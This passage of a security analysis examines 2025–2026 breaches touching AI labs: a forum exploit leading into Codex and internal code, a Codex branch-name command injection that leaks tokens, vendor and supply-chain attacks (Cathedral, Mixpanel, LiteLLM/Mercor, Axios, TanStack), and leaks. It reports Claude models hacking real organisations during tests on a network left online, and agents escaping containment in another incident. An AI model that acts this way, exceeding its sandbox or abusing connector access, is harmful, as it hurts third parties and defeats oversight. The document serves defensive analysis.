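| Forum server | The researchers controlled it | Hacktron; OpenAI and Discourse confirm the flaw |
| Employees' ChatGPT and Codex accounts | They took over at least one | Hacktron, which mentions several but describes one in detail |
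| Internal code repository | They opened a pull request; OpenAI found "limited reads" | Hacktron and OpenAI |
| Slack and email | Reachable in theory; no account reports that they looked | Hacktron |
| Model weights | Probably not in the repository | Unnamed people who know OpenAI's systems, cited by Mint |

Hacktron says it proved its access without looking at any internal code. OpenAI's review found limited reads of code changes and metadata (information about the repository, such as file names and dates). Both statements may be true, because a coding agent normally has to look around a repository before it can propose a change, and Codex may have read things the researchers never saw.

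A malicious intruder could have read far more. According to Mint's unnamed sources, the repository holds many of OpenAI's algorithmic secrets. Willison (2025) quotes a former employee who described it as one giant repository, mostly in Python. Keeping so much code together is convenient for engineers, but a single permission may then give access to most of it. Changing the code would have been harder than reading it, because an intruder would have needed a reviewer to accept the change or a second stolen account to approve it.

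It is less clear whether the researchers could have read Slack and email. Hacktron says only that people can connect such services to ChatGPT and Codex, but Tom's Hardware's *Hackers breach OpenAI using Claude tools* reports that the employee's account was directly linked to both. If so, Slack would probably have revealed more than email. The former employee whom Willison quotes wrote in *Reflections on OpenAI* that everything at the company ran on Slack and that he received perhaps ten emails while there.

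Press accounts also differ on how the researchers got the tokens. Mint reports that they found users' tokens on the forum's server and were surprised that ChatGPT accepted them. Hacktron writes that it suspected before the attack that the forum could provide a path into other services. Tom's Hardware describes session tokens from the forum's database, and blames the forum for not separating its sessions from those of other OpenAI services. OpenAI's statement fits best with access tokens that had overly broad permissions, because the fix included narrowing them. ChatGPT would not normally accept a record of a forum session. But OpenAI has not published enough detail to settle the question.

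The accounts also differ on how much of the work the AI did. In Hacktron's account, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 found the flaw in the image library but couldn't produce a reliable attack. Anthropic released Opus 5 on the evening of 24 July, and within hours the new model had produced one. The researchers then left it running against their own copy of the forum software, and it broke in while they were away. Tom's Hardware reports that the researchers found the outdated library themselves and did everything after the break-in at the forum by hand. In both accounts, people chose the target, and Hacktron acknowledges that skilled human guidance remained important throughout its campaign.

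Trent (2026), in *Claude Didn’t Hack OpenAI. OpenAI’s OpSec Did*, argues that headlines about Claude missed the point, because Claude helped break into a forum but OpenAI's login system gave access from there to the code. He is right about the login system. Hacktron itself says that a break-in at any service using OpenAI's SSO would have led to the same access. A dishonest administrator at Discourse could presumably have gained that access without AI help.

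Trent is less convincing when he treats the outdated library as a basic failure that a competent security team would have prevented. OpenAI didn't run the server, and the fix had never been labeled as a security fix. TechRadar's *'The prophecy is fulfilled'* (2026) reports that Discourse later rated the flaw 8.8 out of 10 for severity, but nobody had rated it a year earlier. A lab can't expect every vendor to find such flaws in time, but it can control what a vendor's server can do with the lab's employees' tokens.

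The AI still affected the timing. The researchers failed on 24 July with one model and succeeded the next morning with another, although neither OpenAI nor Discourse had changed anything in between. Mint also quotes the security firm ThreatDown, which says that criminals can buy illicit access to similar cyber-enabled AI accounts for as little as $800. OpenAI seems to have taken the summer's incidents seriously. Its president, Greg Brockman, said the company had moved a quarter of its production engineers to defence, where they had found and fixed serious issues.

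### Why agents with connectors make the problem worse

Someone who steals an AI assistant account gets the user's conversations and access to everything the account's connectors can open. If an engineer has connected her assistant to the code repository, Slack, her email and a shared drive, an intruder in her account can explore those four systems too. Some of them may have connectors of their own.

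The scheduling app in the recruiter's case had a single job and needed only her email and calendar. But an AI agent becomes more useful with every system it can open, so users have a reason to keep adding connectors. It also accepts general instructions, so a thief who controls an agent's account can ask it to find the latest experiments on a subject and summarise them. With an older app, the thief had to work out how the data was organised.

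Such requests are also hard to spot. An engineer connects her agent so that it can do work like reading 50 files and proposing a change. GitHub numbers a repository's pull requests and similar items in sequence, and Hacktron's was number 1,186,742. In a repository that busy, one more proposed edit to a documentation file would hardly stand out.

AI labs face an additional difficulty because their staff use the products they sell. An ordinary software firm might treat a login flaw in a public product like ChatGPT or Codex as a danger to its customers. At OpenAI, the same flaw was also a way into the company's research code. The login system for a public product therefore needs to be secure enough to protect the most sensitive system that any employee has connected to it, unless employees use separate accounts for internal work.

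### Stealing a token from the agent itself

Intruders can also attack the connector directly. In December 2025, Phantom Labs, the research team of the security company BeyondTrust, told OpenAI that Codex could leak the tokens it used to log in to GitHub. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI Codex vulnerability enabled GitHub token theft via command injection, report finds* (2026), Codex sets up a container for each task, which is a temporary workspace closed off from other tasks. It copies the code into the container and logs in to GitHub with a short-lived OAuth token.

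The user also chooses a branch, a named, separate line of work on the code. Codex used the branch's name while preparing the container but did not check it for commands. Somebody with permission to create branches could therefore hide a command in a branch's name. When a colleague started a Codex task on that branch, the container ran the command, which could send the colleague's token to the attacker.

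The attacker first needed write access to the repository, but a contractor with access to one project might have taken the token of a senior engineer with access to dozens. According to SiliconANGLE, the danger was greatest in companies that had given Codex broad permissions across their repositories. The researchers also showed that one malicious branch could affect several people working on the same project. SecurityWeek's *Critical Vulnerability in OpenAI Codex Allowed GitHub Token Compromise* notes that in open-source projects, those people may work for different organisations.

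The tokens' short lifetimes gave only partial protection. The researchers automated the process of copying a token and using it before it expired, which a person might be too slow to do. A token that lasts an hour gives a program plenty of time to download a repository, but a thief can't use it again the next month.

Hackread's *OpenAI Codex Vulnerability Allowed Attackers to Steal GitHub Tokens* dates the report of the flaw to 16 December and a first fix to 23 December. By 30 January 2026, OpenAI had added stronger checks on commands and limited what the tokens could access. It gave the flaw its highest priority rating on 5 February. In *The Branch Name That Stole Your Tokens*, Vaughan (2026) considers the flaw fully fixed by that date and reports no evidence that anyone had used it in a real attack. Attacks could have gone unnoticed, however, because using a stolen token produces much the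 same records as normal use.

OpenAI had tightened its GitHub tokens about six months before Hacktron's break-in, but this did not prevent it. Phantom Labs had shown how to extract a token from Codex. Hacktron didn't need to, because it controlled the employee's account and could tell Codex to use the connection as usual. Better protection for stored tokens does little against an intruder who can instruct the agent that holds them, so the lab also has to limit what the agent may do when instructions seem to come from the account's owner.

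An attacker can steal many companies' OAuth tokens at once by breaching a vendor that stores them. The 2025 attack involving Salesloft, a sales software company, compromised more than 700 organisations, mainly through stolen OAuth tokens, according to SecurityWeek. A customer's strong passwords, hardware keys and sound SSO system do not stop an attacker who takes the customer's token from the vendor and uses it before anyone revokes it.

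## Business software, contractors and testing firms

OpenAI repaired its own login system within a day of Hacktron's report, but a lab can't itself repair a product that another company writes and runs. Labs buy many such products and also depend on contractors and testing firms, so an attacker who fails to break into a lab may be able to break into one of its suppliers instead.

### What a vendor holds and what it can open

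Suppose a lab buys an online recruiting service that runs on the vendor's machines. The vendor's database then holds applicants' names, interview notes and salary offers. To save the recruiters time, an administrator also lets the service read their calendars and post in the lab's chat.

An attacker who finds a flaw in the service may be able to copy the lab's records straight from the vendor's database. The lab's own monitoring would not record this, because it involves none of the lab's computers. As with the scheduling app described earlier, the attacker may also get into the lab's systems through the service's connector, and this would look much like the service's normal work in the lab's logs.

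The lab's engineers could start fixing a flaw in their own code as soon as they heard of it, but with a flaw in the recruiting service they can only report it and wait, or disconnect the service. Disconnecting a survey tool is easy, but disconnecting payroll in the last week of the month is disruptive. The lab may not know it has to choose until the vendor notices the break-in and tells it. The lab does control how much data it hands over and how broad a permission it grants. It usually decides both on the day it installs the product, when everyone wants to get it working.

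Companies outside the AI industry have this problem too. South Korea's privacy regulator received 1,019 reports of personal data breaches from January to October 2026, against 447 in the whole of 2025, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea launches emergency response as AI-powered hacking surges*. That is about 2.7 times as many per month. An official at the regulator singled out the sharp increase in hackers who use stolen accounts or keys to get in as legitimate users. Other breaches involved servers run by contractors or abandoned test servers. Part of the rise may come from companies reporting breaches more readily.

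### Cathedral's route into Anthropic

In October 2026 Cathedral, an American security start-up a few months old, got into some of Anthropic's business systems through software that Anthropic buys from other companies. Cathedral was taking part in Anthropic's bug bounty. The Washington Post first reported the story on 26 October, from a draft of Cathedral's report, and Inc. Russia retold it in detail.

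Anthropic told the newspaper that Cathedral spent several days trying to break into Anthropic's own software. When that failed, it turned to the commercial products Anthropic uses for sales and administration. Big Bang News' *Hackeo a Anthropic* (2026) describes how Cathedral's AI agents searched the outside services connected to Anthropic, found flaws in them and used the flaws to move towards internal systems. In less than 12 hours the agents found paths to meeting transcripts, details of salaries and job offers, and Slack messages about Anthropic's most advanced models. Cathedral informed the vendors, but nobody has publicly named them, so outsiders can't tell how hard the flaws were to find or whether other labs use the same products.

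Cathedral changed its target as well as its method when it switched from people to agents, so the comparison can't show which change mattered more. TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours* roughly presents the result as agents succeeding in hours where people had failed for days. Anthropic attributes the result to the difference between its own software and its vendors', which is at least as plausible.

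The two companies also describe what Cathedral reached in different terms.

| Material | Cathedral's draft report | Anthropic's statements |
|---|---|---|
| Meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers | Its agents found paths to them | Confirm access to a "limited set" of sales, personnel and IT systems, but not these categories |
| Slack messages about advanced models | Its agents found paths to them | Do not confirm this |
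| Contact details and basic account records of some customers and partners | Not among the main findings that the press reported | Confirm access |
| Customers' conversations with Claude, source code, weights | No reported claim of access | Deny access |

Cathedral says it kept its access to data to a minimum, in line with industry practice, so it may have opened only a few records to prove that it could reach the files. A thief would have had no reason to limit what they read.

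Anthropic said that its monitoring had detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and added, "We shut off their access the same day." *앤트로픽서 국내 기업 계정 100여 건 유출* (서 and 최, 2026), a later article on the South Korean news site iNews24, reports that Cathedral got in on 8 October and that Anthropic became aware of it on the 10th. "The same day" therefore means the day Anthropic discovered the intrusion, not the day it began. Cathedral had access for between one and three days, at least twice as long as its agents had needed to find the data.

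Monitoring that catches an intruder on the third day is still useful, because a spy would want to stay for months and almost none of the companies Hacktron tested are known to have noticed the intrusion. But monitoring that slow can't protect records that someone can copy in an afternoon. Infobae's *Hackearon a Anthropic en 12 horas* (2026) also observes that detecting an intrusion isn't the same as stopping it.

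Anthropic then disconnected the affected services and reconnected them only after the vendors confirmed that the flaws were fixed. It found no sign that anyone else had used the flaws. It also had Cathedral confirm in writing that it had deleted the data and would not use it further. These steps were sensible, but Anthropic relied on the vendors' word about the fixes and Cathedral's word about the data.

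### What the South Korean customers lost

The Korean reports are also the best source on whose data Cathedral reached. They cover about 100 business accounts in South Korea. The exposed details included names, email addresses, account and organisation numbers, subscription plans, and usage and spending figures. In 김's *앤스로픽 클로드, 국내 기업 계정 100여개 정보 유출*, a member of Anthropic's technical staff says that Cathedral did not reach prompts, outputs or payment information. Knowing which companies pay for Claude and how much they use it would still help a rival's sales team.

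Anthropic was much slower to tell people about the leak than to shut it off.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 October | Cathedral gets into Anthropic's systems |
| 10 October | Anthropic notices and blocks access |
| 26 October | The Washington Post publishes the story |
| 31 October | Anthropic reports the leak to South Korea's privacy regulator |
| 7 November | Anthropic notifies business customers |
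| 10 November | The regulator opens a formal investigation |

South Korean law gives a company 72 hours from learning of a qualifying leak to inform both the regulator and the people affected. 서 and 최 (2026) calculate in *앤트로픽, 정보 유출 인지 21일 뒤 신고* that Anthropic took 21 days to inform the regulator and 28 to inform the people affected. Each missed deadline can bring a fine of up to 30 million won. The regulator had not reached a decision when the article appeared, and Anthropic did not answer the reporters' questions. It might argue that it knew of an intrusion on 10 October but learned only later that Korean customers' details were involved. Working out whose details were involved is harder when the records sit in several vendors' products, each with its own logs, and customers have to wait while the company does so.

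### How far to trust either side

Anthropic accuses Cathedral of exaggerating the consequences for national security, and of breaking the bounty's rules by not disclosing everything it did inside the systems. Cathedral's answer about minimal access doesn't quite address the second accusation, because a researcher can read very little and still fail to list every system they entered. Anthropic's and its vendors' records might settle this, but neither has published them.

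Sources also disagree on whether the access was authorised. UA.News' *Cathedral startup gained access to Anthropic data in under 12 hours* describes it as authorised testing, while Anthropic says in the Korean press that a participant broke the rules and gained unauthorised access. A bounty permits testing only under certain conditions, so both descriptions could be defended until someone establishes whether Cathedral met them.

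Both companies benefit if their own version is believed. Cathedral sells AI-based security to the American government and to businesses, and Infobae remarks that a frightening report is its best advertising. Former members of DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting office, founded the company, which has raised $160 million. Investors value it at $1.4 billion, a figure that TechRadar mistakenly gives as Anthropic's valuation. One founder, Gavin Kliger, was until recently the Pentagon's chief data officer. teiss' *DOGE alumni launch military cyber startup* reports that while there he was involved in the department's legal fight with Anthropic over military use of its models. Anthropic is preparing to sell shares to the public, according to TechRadar, and would rather not alarm investors.

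Alex Stamos, the head of security at the AI company Cognition, reviewed the findings at the Post's request and thought that Cathedral had found something serious. He called connecting third-party applications to company systems a huge problem for any business, and said that Anthropic could have done much better. He based his judgement on Cathedral's findings, and nothing indicates that he saw Anthropic's records. Still, his opinion is hard to dismiss as marketing, and Anthropic has acknowledged that it needs to improve the security and monitoring of third-party software.

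A senior Trump administration official told the Post that if "a bunch of kids" could do this, China might not be far behind. Cathedral's founders have more money and experience than the phrase suggests. They also had much less reason to hide than spies would, because they were taking part in a bounty. A foreign agency that set off Anthropic's monitoring on the third day might lose its access and the use of the flaws it had exploited. But it could spend months on preparation, and it would not have reported its findings to Anthropic. The official is probably right that a capable state could have got in, though nothing published shows how long it could have stayed.

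### Customer data at Mixpanel

Cathedral used vendors' products to move into Anthropic's systems. When hackers broke into Mixpanel, an American analytics company, in November 2025, they took data about OpenAI's customers without entering OpenAI's systems.

Companies use Mixpanel to learn how people use their websites. A page that uses such a service typically loads a small program in the visitor's browser that records events such as clicks and sends them to the vendor. The company can attach a name or email address to each record so that its staff can see what a particular customer did. OpenAI used Mixpanel on the website where developers manage their API accounts.

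The hackers got into some of Mixpanel's systems with a deceptive text message, according to SiliconANGLE's *Mixpanel breach compromises some OpenAI API users' account data* (2025), which dates the detection to 8 November. OpenAI's *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025) gives 9 November as the date Mixpanel became aware of the intruder, who had exported a set of customer data. Mixpanel told OpenAI that it was investigating, but did not share the affected data until 25 November. OpenAI published its notice the next day. For about 16 days, OpenAI couldn't examine what the hackers had taken because Mixpanel had the only copy of the evidence.

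The data may have included customers' names, email addresses, approximate locations, browsers and operating systems, the websites that had referred them, and their user or organisation IDs. It contained no chats, API requests, passwords, keys or payment details. OpenAI confirmed that login tokens were unaffected, and it did not advise anyone to change a password.

The main danger was fraud. A criminal with these records could write to a developer, quote the correct organisation number, and mention a suspicious login from the developer's own city and browser. These details would make the message far more convincing than a generic one. OpenAI warned users about such messages and reminded them that it never asks for passwords or API keys by email.

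In December OpenAI clarified who was affected. It had originally mentioned only API users, but the data also covered a limited number of ChatGPT users who had sent help requests or logged in to the developer site. OpenAI says it identified and notified all of them at the start. Someone who had only asked the help centre a question probably would not have expected an analytics firm to hold a record of it.

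OpenAI stopped using Mixpanel, began wider reviews of its other vendors and raised its security requirements for them. Dropping a vendor stops it from collecting more data but doesn't recover files that a thief has already exported. A lab can limit the harm more by sending vendors less data before a breach. An analytics service needs only a random number for each visitor to count how many abandon a page, and the lab can keep the list that matches numbers to names on its own systems. Product staff then have to look customers up in a second place, but a thief who took the vendor's records would get no names or email addresses.

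OpenAI stressed that its own systems had not been breached. That is accurate, and it explains why the attack went no further. But the customers had given their details to OpenAI, and most had no say in where OpenAI sent them.

### Mercor and the poisoned library

Mercor, an American start-up that supplies training data, handles material much closer to a lab's research than Mixpanel's records, which described visits to a website. It recruits experts in fields such as medicine, law and literature to help produce the data. Its customers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*).

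A contractor of this sort needs to know what the lab wants. If a lab orders 2,000 hard questions on tax law, with model answers and marking instructions, the order suggests that the lab considers its model weak at tax law. It also shows how the lab measures improvement. A rival who stole the files could train its own model on the same questions without paying to commission them. Securing the lab's research network does not protect any part of its research plan that it has sent to an outside company.

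By 2 April 2026 Mercor had confirmed a security incident that it linked to LiteLLM, a free code library that programmers use to connect applications to AI services. Mercor said it was one of thousands of companies affected. This was a software supply-chain attack, in which hackers tamper with code that their victims take from someone else, and it began at least two steps before it reached Mercor.

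1. LiteLLM's maintainers used Trivy, a security scanner, in their automated system for building and releasing new versions. They think that the attack probably started there.
2. Hackers got control of a maintainer's account. On 24 March they used it to publish two harmful versions of LiteLLM on PyPI, the public site from which programmers download Python code, as TechInformed's *Mercor confirms security incident tied to compromised LiteLLM packages* relates.
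3. Companies that installed those versions also installed code designed to collect passwords and access keys.
4. Someone obtained data from Mercor. Lapsus$, a gang known for extortion, later claimed to have it.

The maintainers took the harmful versions down within hours of the discovery. Programmers typically download LiteLLM millions of times a day, according to figures from the security firm Snyk that Nolan cites. Even one million a day would be more than 40,000 an hour, although many of those downloads are of older versions or are repeats by the same machines. LiteLLM released a clean version the following Monday, according to Smalley's *Mercor confirms security incident tied to LiteLLM supply chain attack*.

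The last step is the least certain. Researchers attribute the harmful code to a different group, TeamPCP, and Nolan found it unclear how Lapsus$ had obtained Mercor's data. Researchers at the security firm Wiz believe the two groups had recently begun working together. Mercor did not answer questions about Lapsus$'s claims.

Smalley reports that Lapsus$ claimed hundreds of gigabytes, while Nolan gives a total of up to four terabytes, including source code and database records. The samples the gang published appeared to include Slack data, internal support tickets and two videos of conversations between Mercor's AI systems and its contractors. The volume is a poor measure of the damage, since the instructions for a secret project might take up less space than a photograph. Recorded conversations could account for much of the total, because a terabyte holds roughly 1,000 hours of video.

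According to unconfirmed reports, the breach exposed customers' datasets and information about their projects. OECD's *Supply Chain Attack on LiteLLM Exposes AI Data, Disrupts Industry Partnerships* (2026), an entry with an AI-generated summary in a public register of AI incidents, adds that Meta halted its work with Mercor. Meta evidently took the possibility seriously enough to interrupt a supply of training data. The halt doesn't prove the thieves had any of Meta's material, since a cautious customer would stop sending files until it knew whether its data had been taken.

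Mercor's customers could have done little about the original flaw. A lab signs a contract with Mercor, whose programmers choose LiteLLM, whose maintainers choose Trivy. In a security questionnaire, the lab might ask Mercor how quickly it installs updates, but it is unlikely to ask which scanner a free library's maintainers run before each release. The lab can limit in advance how much one contractor learns by giving projects neutral names, dividing sensitive work among several suppliers and requiring them to delete files when a job ends. However, splitting the work also gives attackers more companies to break into.

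### The reported access to Claude Mythos

The Mercor breach may also have helped outsiders use Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had limited to selected organisations because it was so good at finding and exploiting zero-days. In April 2026 an Anthropic spokesperson said that the company was looking into a report of "unauthorised access to Claude Mythos Preview through one of our third-party vendor environments" (The Owner, *Hackers Breach Elite Cyber Model Ahead Of White House Meeting*, 2026).

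The link to Mercor comes from *Explained*, an analysis of the breach by the security company Halborn. According to Halborn, the stolen information included Anthropic's naming conventions for its tools, which unauthorised users used to work out how to reach Mythos.

A program that uses a lab's models normally sends a login key and the name of the model to use. If the lab's service checks only that the key is valid, anyone with a working key can use an unannounced model by guessing its name. The service should also check whether that particular customer or contractor may use that model, so that a correct guess produces an error message. According to Anthropic's statement, the access took place inside a vendor's environment, so the users presumably had a working contractor login already, and they used the naming conventions to work out the model's name.

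On that reading, Anthropic's more serious problem was that a contractor's login gave access to a model the contractor may not have needed for the work. Secret names make guessing harder, but they leak easily because they appear in instructions, error messages and invoices that many people outside the lab see.

The evidence for the Mercor connection is weak. Anthropic's statement confirms an investigation but doesn't mention Mercor or naming conventions. The timing fits, since hackers published the harmful LiteLLM versions on 24 March and The Owner's article appeared on 24 April. But people who already worked with Anthropic's models could have guessed the name without any stolen files.

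Using a model is also less serious than stealing its weights, because Anthropic can close a contractor's account in minutes. But the users keep any answers they have already received. That would hardly matter with most chatbots, but a single answer from a model that Anthropic held back for its skill at finding unknown flaws could describe a way into software that millions of people use.

### Testing firms and a missing barrier

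Labs give some suppliers, such as testing firms, access to powerful models on purpose. To find out whether a new model could carry out a cyberattack, a tester gives it hacking tools and a practice network to attack. That network should have no internet connection, so that whatever the model does stays inside it.

At the end of July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during such tests. According to PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*, the models had received a fictional scenario in which they had to get into another machine on the network and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Two of the organisations told Anthropic they had not noticed the break-ins, and Anthropic was still trying to reach the third.

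The headline of Fortune's *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage* (2026) is misleading. Anthropic and its testing partner had accidentally left the models connected to the internet, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in The Week's *Anthropic’s Claude AI hacked other firms during tests, company says*, so the models did not have to break out to get online. Semafor's *Anthropic says Claude AI model hacked three companies* attributes the error to a misunderstanding and contrasts the case with OpenAI's Hugging Face incident, in which the agents found and exploited flaws to escape.

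OpenAI therefore needed stronger barriers, while Anthropic needed someone to check that a barrier existed. When a lab and a supplier share responsibility for a test, each may assume that the other has disconnected the internet. Before the test begins, a person can check in seconds by trying to reach a harmless outside address from the practice network. If the connection succeeds, the test should not start.

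PBS reports that Anthropic reviewed the incident with Irregular. The firm specialises in testing AI models, and The Information's *Special Report Series* describes its chief executive, Dan Lahav, in an article about the business of hacking OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. If Irregular was also the partner in the faulty tests, as seems likely, the incident is a warning to its other customers too. A testing firm has good reason to reuse one practice network, because this saves work and makes results comparable, but a wrong setting in the original then appears in every copy.

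Suppose three labs each run their own tests, and each has an independent 2 per cent chance per year of mistakenly leaving a test connected to the internet. The chance that all three make the mistake in the same year is 0.02³, or 8 in a million. If all three instead rely on one supplier's practice network, and the supplier has the same chance of making the mistake, the chance that all three are affected rises to 2 per cent. The average number of labs affected per year is 0.06 in both cases, but with a shared supplier one mistake affects all three at once.

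A specialist may well make fewer mistakes than a lab that runs such tests occasionally, and when it finds one it can correct every customer's set-up at once. Outside testing also gives the public a check that it would lose if each lab did all its own testing. But labs that share a supplier can't count its work as several independent safeguards. Irregular itself called for closer cooperation across the industry after the incident, and a lab that finds a fault in a shared practice network can start by telling the supplier's other customers.

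Testing firms are also attractive targets for thieves. They may have access to unreleased models from several companies, sometimes with fewer restrictions than ordinary customers face. Someone who stole one tester's login might therefore reach more than one lab's models. A lab can reduce the risk by giving the tester access only to the model under test, and only during the test.

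## Developer laptops, code packages and publishing tools

A lab's programmers use code written by thousands of strangers who, unlike the testing firms the lab chooses, have no contract with it. They often run this code on the same laptops they use to access the lab's internal code.

### Why a programmer's laptop is a way in

A programmer who wants to show a table of results on a web page might install a free package for tables, which in turn depends on one package for sorting and another for dates. She downloads them from npm, a public registry for JavaScript packages, similar to PyPI for Python, where anyone can publish. If her project lists 40 packages and each depends on 10 others, she installs 440, and she has probably never heard of most of their maintainers.

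A code package normally runs with the permissions of whoever installs it, so a harmful one can read the logins saved on a programmer's laptop and send them to a thief. Her tools save logins for the code repositories, the cloud accounts and sometimes the research machines. Disk encryption doesn't prevent the theft, because the disk is unlocked while she works. Installing updates promptly can increase the risk, because the newest version of a package may be the harmful one.

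Build systems, the automated machines that assemble, test and publish a company's software, have the same weakness. They install packages all day with nobody watching, and they hold the credentials for publishing.

### How an attack through a package works

The attacker first needs a way to publish a new version of a trusted package, such as taking over its maintainer's account. On 31 March 2026, hackers did this to Axios, a JavaScript library, and published two harmful versions that installed a backdoor on Windows, Mac and Linux computers. Google attributed the attack to a North Korean group, according to The Hacker News (2026).

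An attacker can also take over the project's build system. This happened on 11 May to TanStack, a family of free packages for building websites, in the largest wave of a campaign called Mini Shai-Hulud. InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026) reports that the attacker had proposed a harmless-looking change to the project the day before. The build system processed the proposal and kept some tainted files, which it reused while preparing a genuine release. The attacker didn't need to steal an npm password because the build system already had permission to publish. The attacker published 84 harmful versions of 42 packages within six minutes.

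Proof of a package's origin gives little protection against either method. The programming blog Adventures in Nodeland points out that such proof would have correctly identified the maintainer in the Axios case, because the hackers acted through the maintainer's own session. It can't show whether the publisher was in control. OSV's *GHSA-g7cv-rxg3-hmpx* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, records that the harmful versions in the TanStack attack also came through the project's legitimate publishing identity. The build system proved that identity with OpenID Connect, which uses short-lived tokens. These are safer than a permanent publishing password, but not if an intruder controls the machine that requests them.

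The next step, installation, often happens without anyone deciding on it. Many projects are set to use the newest compatible version of a package, so their tools fetch a release that nobody at the company has looked at. One of the affected TanStack packages receives more than 12 million downloads a week, according to figures from the security firm Socket in Infosecurity Magazine's *Mini Shai-Hulud Hits TanStack npm Packages*. That rate amounts to nearly 24,000 downloads in the roughly 20 minutes before outsiders noticed the attack, though many of those would have been of older versions.

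The harmful code ran during installation. It collected cloud credentials, GitHub tokens and the keys that programmers use to log in to other computers. It also looked for other packages the victim maintained and republished them with the same code inside, so it could spread to anyone who installed them.

Thieves may not use stolen credentials straight away. Grafana Labs' *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026) gives a timeline of one such delay. The company, which makes monitoring software, first ran the malicious code at 19:21 UTC on 11 May, about a minute after the first harmful versions appeared. Its staff replaced the credentials they believed were stolen, but missed one. Sixty hours later someone used it, then copied all of the company's repositories and demanded a ransom. Grafana Labs refused to pay. It found no access to customers' production systems,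 and the security firm Mandiant, which it hired for an independent audit, found no evidence that anyone had altered the code delivered to users.

### The two attacks at OpenAI

Both attacks affected OpenAI. According to OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026), a build system that prepared the company's Mac apps for release downloaded and ran one of the harmful Axios versions. That system had access to a signing certificate, the cryptographic credential that shows an app comes from OpenAI. An attacker who obtained it could make a malicious program look like an official copy of ChatGPT or Codex. OpenAI concluded that the attackers had probably not obtained the certificate, partly because of the order in which the build system ran its steps, but replaced it anyway.

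OpenAI traced the problem to the build system's settings, which did not specify an exact version of a tool or set a minimum age for new packages. The company then sped up work to introduce a minimum age and other checks, but had not finished six weeks later.

OpenAI disclosed in *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (13 May 2026) that the attack had affected two employees' devices. Neither device had the new settings that OpenAI says would have prevented the download. Investigators saw unauthorised access to a limited set of internal code repositories that the two employees could open. OpenAI confirmed that the attackers had taken a limited amount of credential material from those repositories, but no other information or code.

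The repositories also contained signing certificates for OpenAI's apps. Unless OpenAI had encrypted them, anyone who could read the code could have copied the certificates. OpenAI isolated the affected devices, ended the users' sessions and changed all the credentials in the repositories. It temporarily restricted software releases and hired an outside forensic firm.

| | Axios library, March 2026 | TanStack, May 2026 |
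|---|---|---|
| How the attackers could publish | Through the maintainer's account | Through the project's build system |
| What ran the harmful code at OpenAI | A build system for Mac apps | Two employees' devices |
| What the thieves took | Probably nothing | A limited amount of credential material |
| Apps that needed new certificates | Mac | Mac, Windows, iPhone and Android |
| OpenAI's statement | 10 April, ten days later | 13 May, two days later |
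| Deadline for Mac users to update | 8 May | 12 June |

The deadlines left the old certificates valid for about a month. Cancelling them immediately could have stopped people from installing genuine OpenAI apps or opening them for the first time. Apple checks Mac apps before release, and OpenAI worked with Apple to block approval of new apps signed with an old certificate. A Mac would therefore block a fake app by default, although its owner could override the warning.

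OpenAI found no evidence that anyone had accessed user data, compromised its production systems or intellectual property, altered its software, or misused the stolen credentials. But it published its statement on 13 May, and the thief at Grafana Labs first used the missed credential on 14 May. Two days without signs of misuse were therefore weak evidence that OpenAI was safe. OpenAI also replaced all the credentials in the affected repositories, which is more reassuring, though Grafana Labs had also believed that it had replaced everything.

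OpenAI did not disclose which or how many repositories the intruders opened, or whether any held research code. It also did not say what the stolen credentials gave access to, how long the malware ran, or whether its own monitoring or an outsider detected the intrusion. The seriousness of the theft depends heavily on these details, since a password for a test website and a key to a training cluster could both count as limited credential material. The assurance about production systems may not cover training clusters, because companies generally use that term for the systems that serve customers. The assurance about intellectual property should cover research, but outsiders can't check how thoroughly OpenAI looked. Writing for the privacy association IAPP, Sharma accepts that OpenAI's statement matters but adds that it "has a boundary". He uses the case to discuss what evidence companies should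 keep under the EU's AI Act when a supplier has a security incident.

### What a waiting period can prevent

With a minimum release age, a company's tools ignore any package version published less than, say, 24 hours ago. That delay would have been long enough to avoid the harmful TanStack versions. It would also have avoided the harmful LiteLLM versions linked to the Mercor breach, because the maintainers removed them within hours.

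The method depends on someone else finding the problem during the wait. InfoQ reports that TanStack learned of the attack from outside researchers, and acknowledged that the attack might have gone unnoticed for far longer if the malware hadn't accidentally broken some tests. A more careful attacker could write code that does nothing for a week. A wait also delays urgent fixes unless staff make an exception, and they wouldn't have known to make one for the unlabelled fix behind the OpenAI forum break-in.

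Applying the rule to only some machines protects a company less than it might expect, because a thief may need only one infected machine. Suppose a company has 2,000 programmers' machines, and each unprotected machine has a 2 per cent chance of installing a particular harmful version. With no protection, about 40 machines would install it. If the company protects 95 per cent of its machines, 100 remain unprotected and the expected number of infections falls to two, but the chance of at least one infection is still about 87 per cent (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰).

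The company can also limit what a thief gains from an infected machine. Grafana Labs afterwards required each repository to switch to short-lived credentials with narrow permissions before normal work on it could resume. A credential that expired after an hour would have been useless to a thief who waited 60 hours to use it. Programmers can also turn off the scripts that run when a package is installed. OSV recommends this as a temporary measure, but some packages need the scripts to work.

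### Anthropic's accidental releases

The tools labs use to publish software and web pages can release material the labs meant to keep private. Anthropic made two such mistakes within a week in March 2026, with no attacker involved.

The first incident involved Anthropic's content management system, the software staff use to prepare pages for the company's website. On 26 March, Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model* that close to 3,000 unpublished files were open to anyone who knew how to request them. The system made every uploaded file public unless someone marked it as private. Many of the files were unused pictures and logos, but others described an invitation-only retreat for European chief executives and an unreleased AI model. The title of one image mentioned an employee's parental leave.

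Anthropic blamed "human error in the CMS configuration" and said that the files did not involve its core infrastructure, AI systems, customer data or security architecture. Fortune (2026) reports that the company stopped the public from searching the store and retrieving documents from it after the magazine alerted it.

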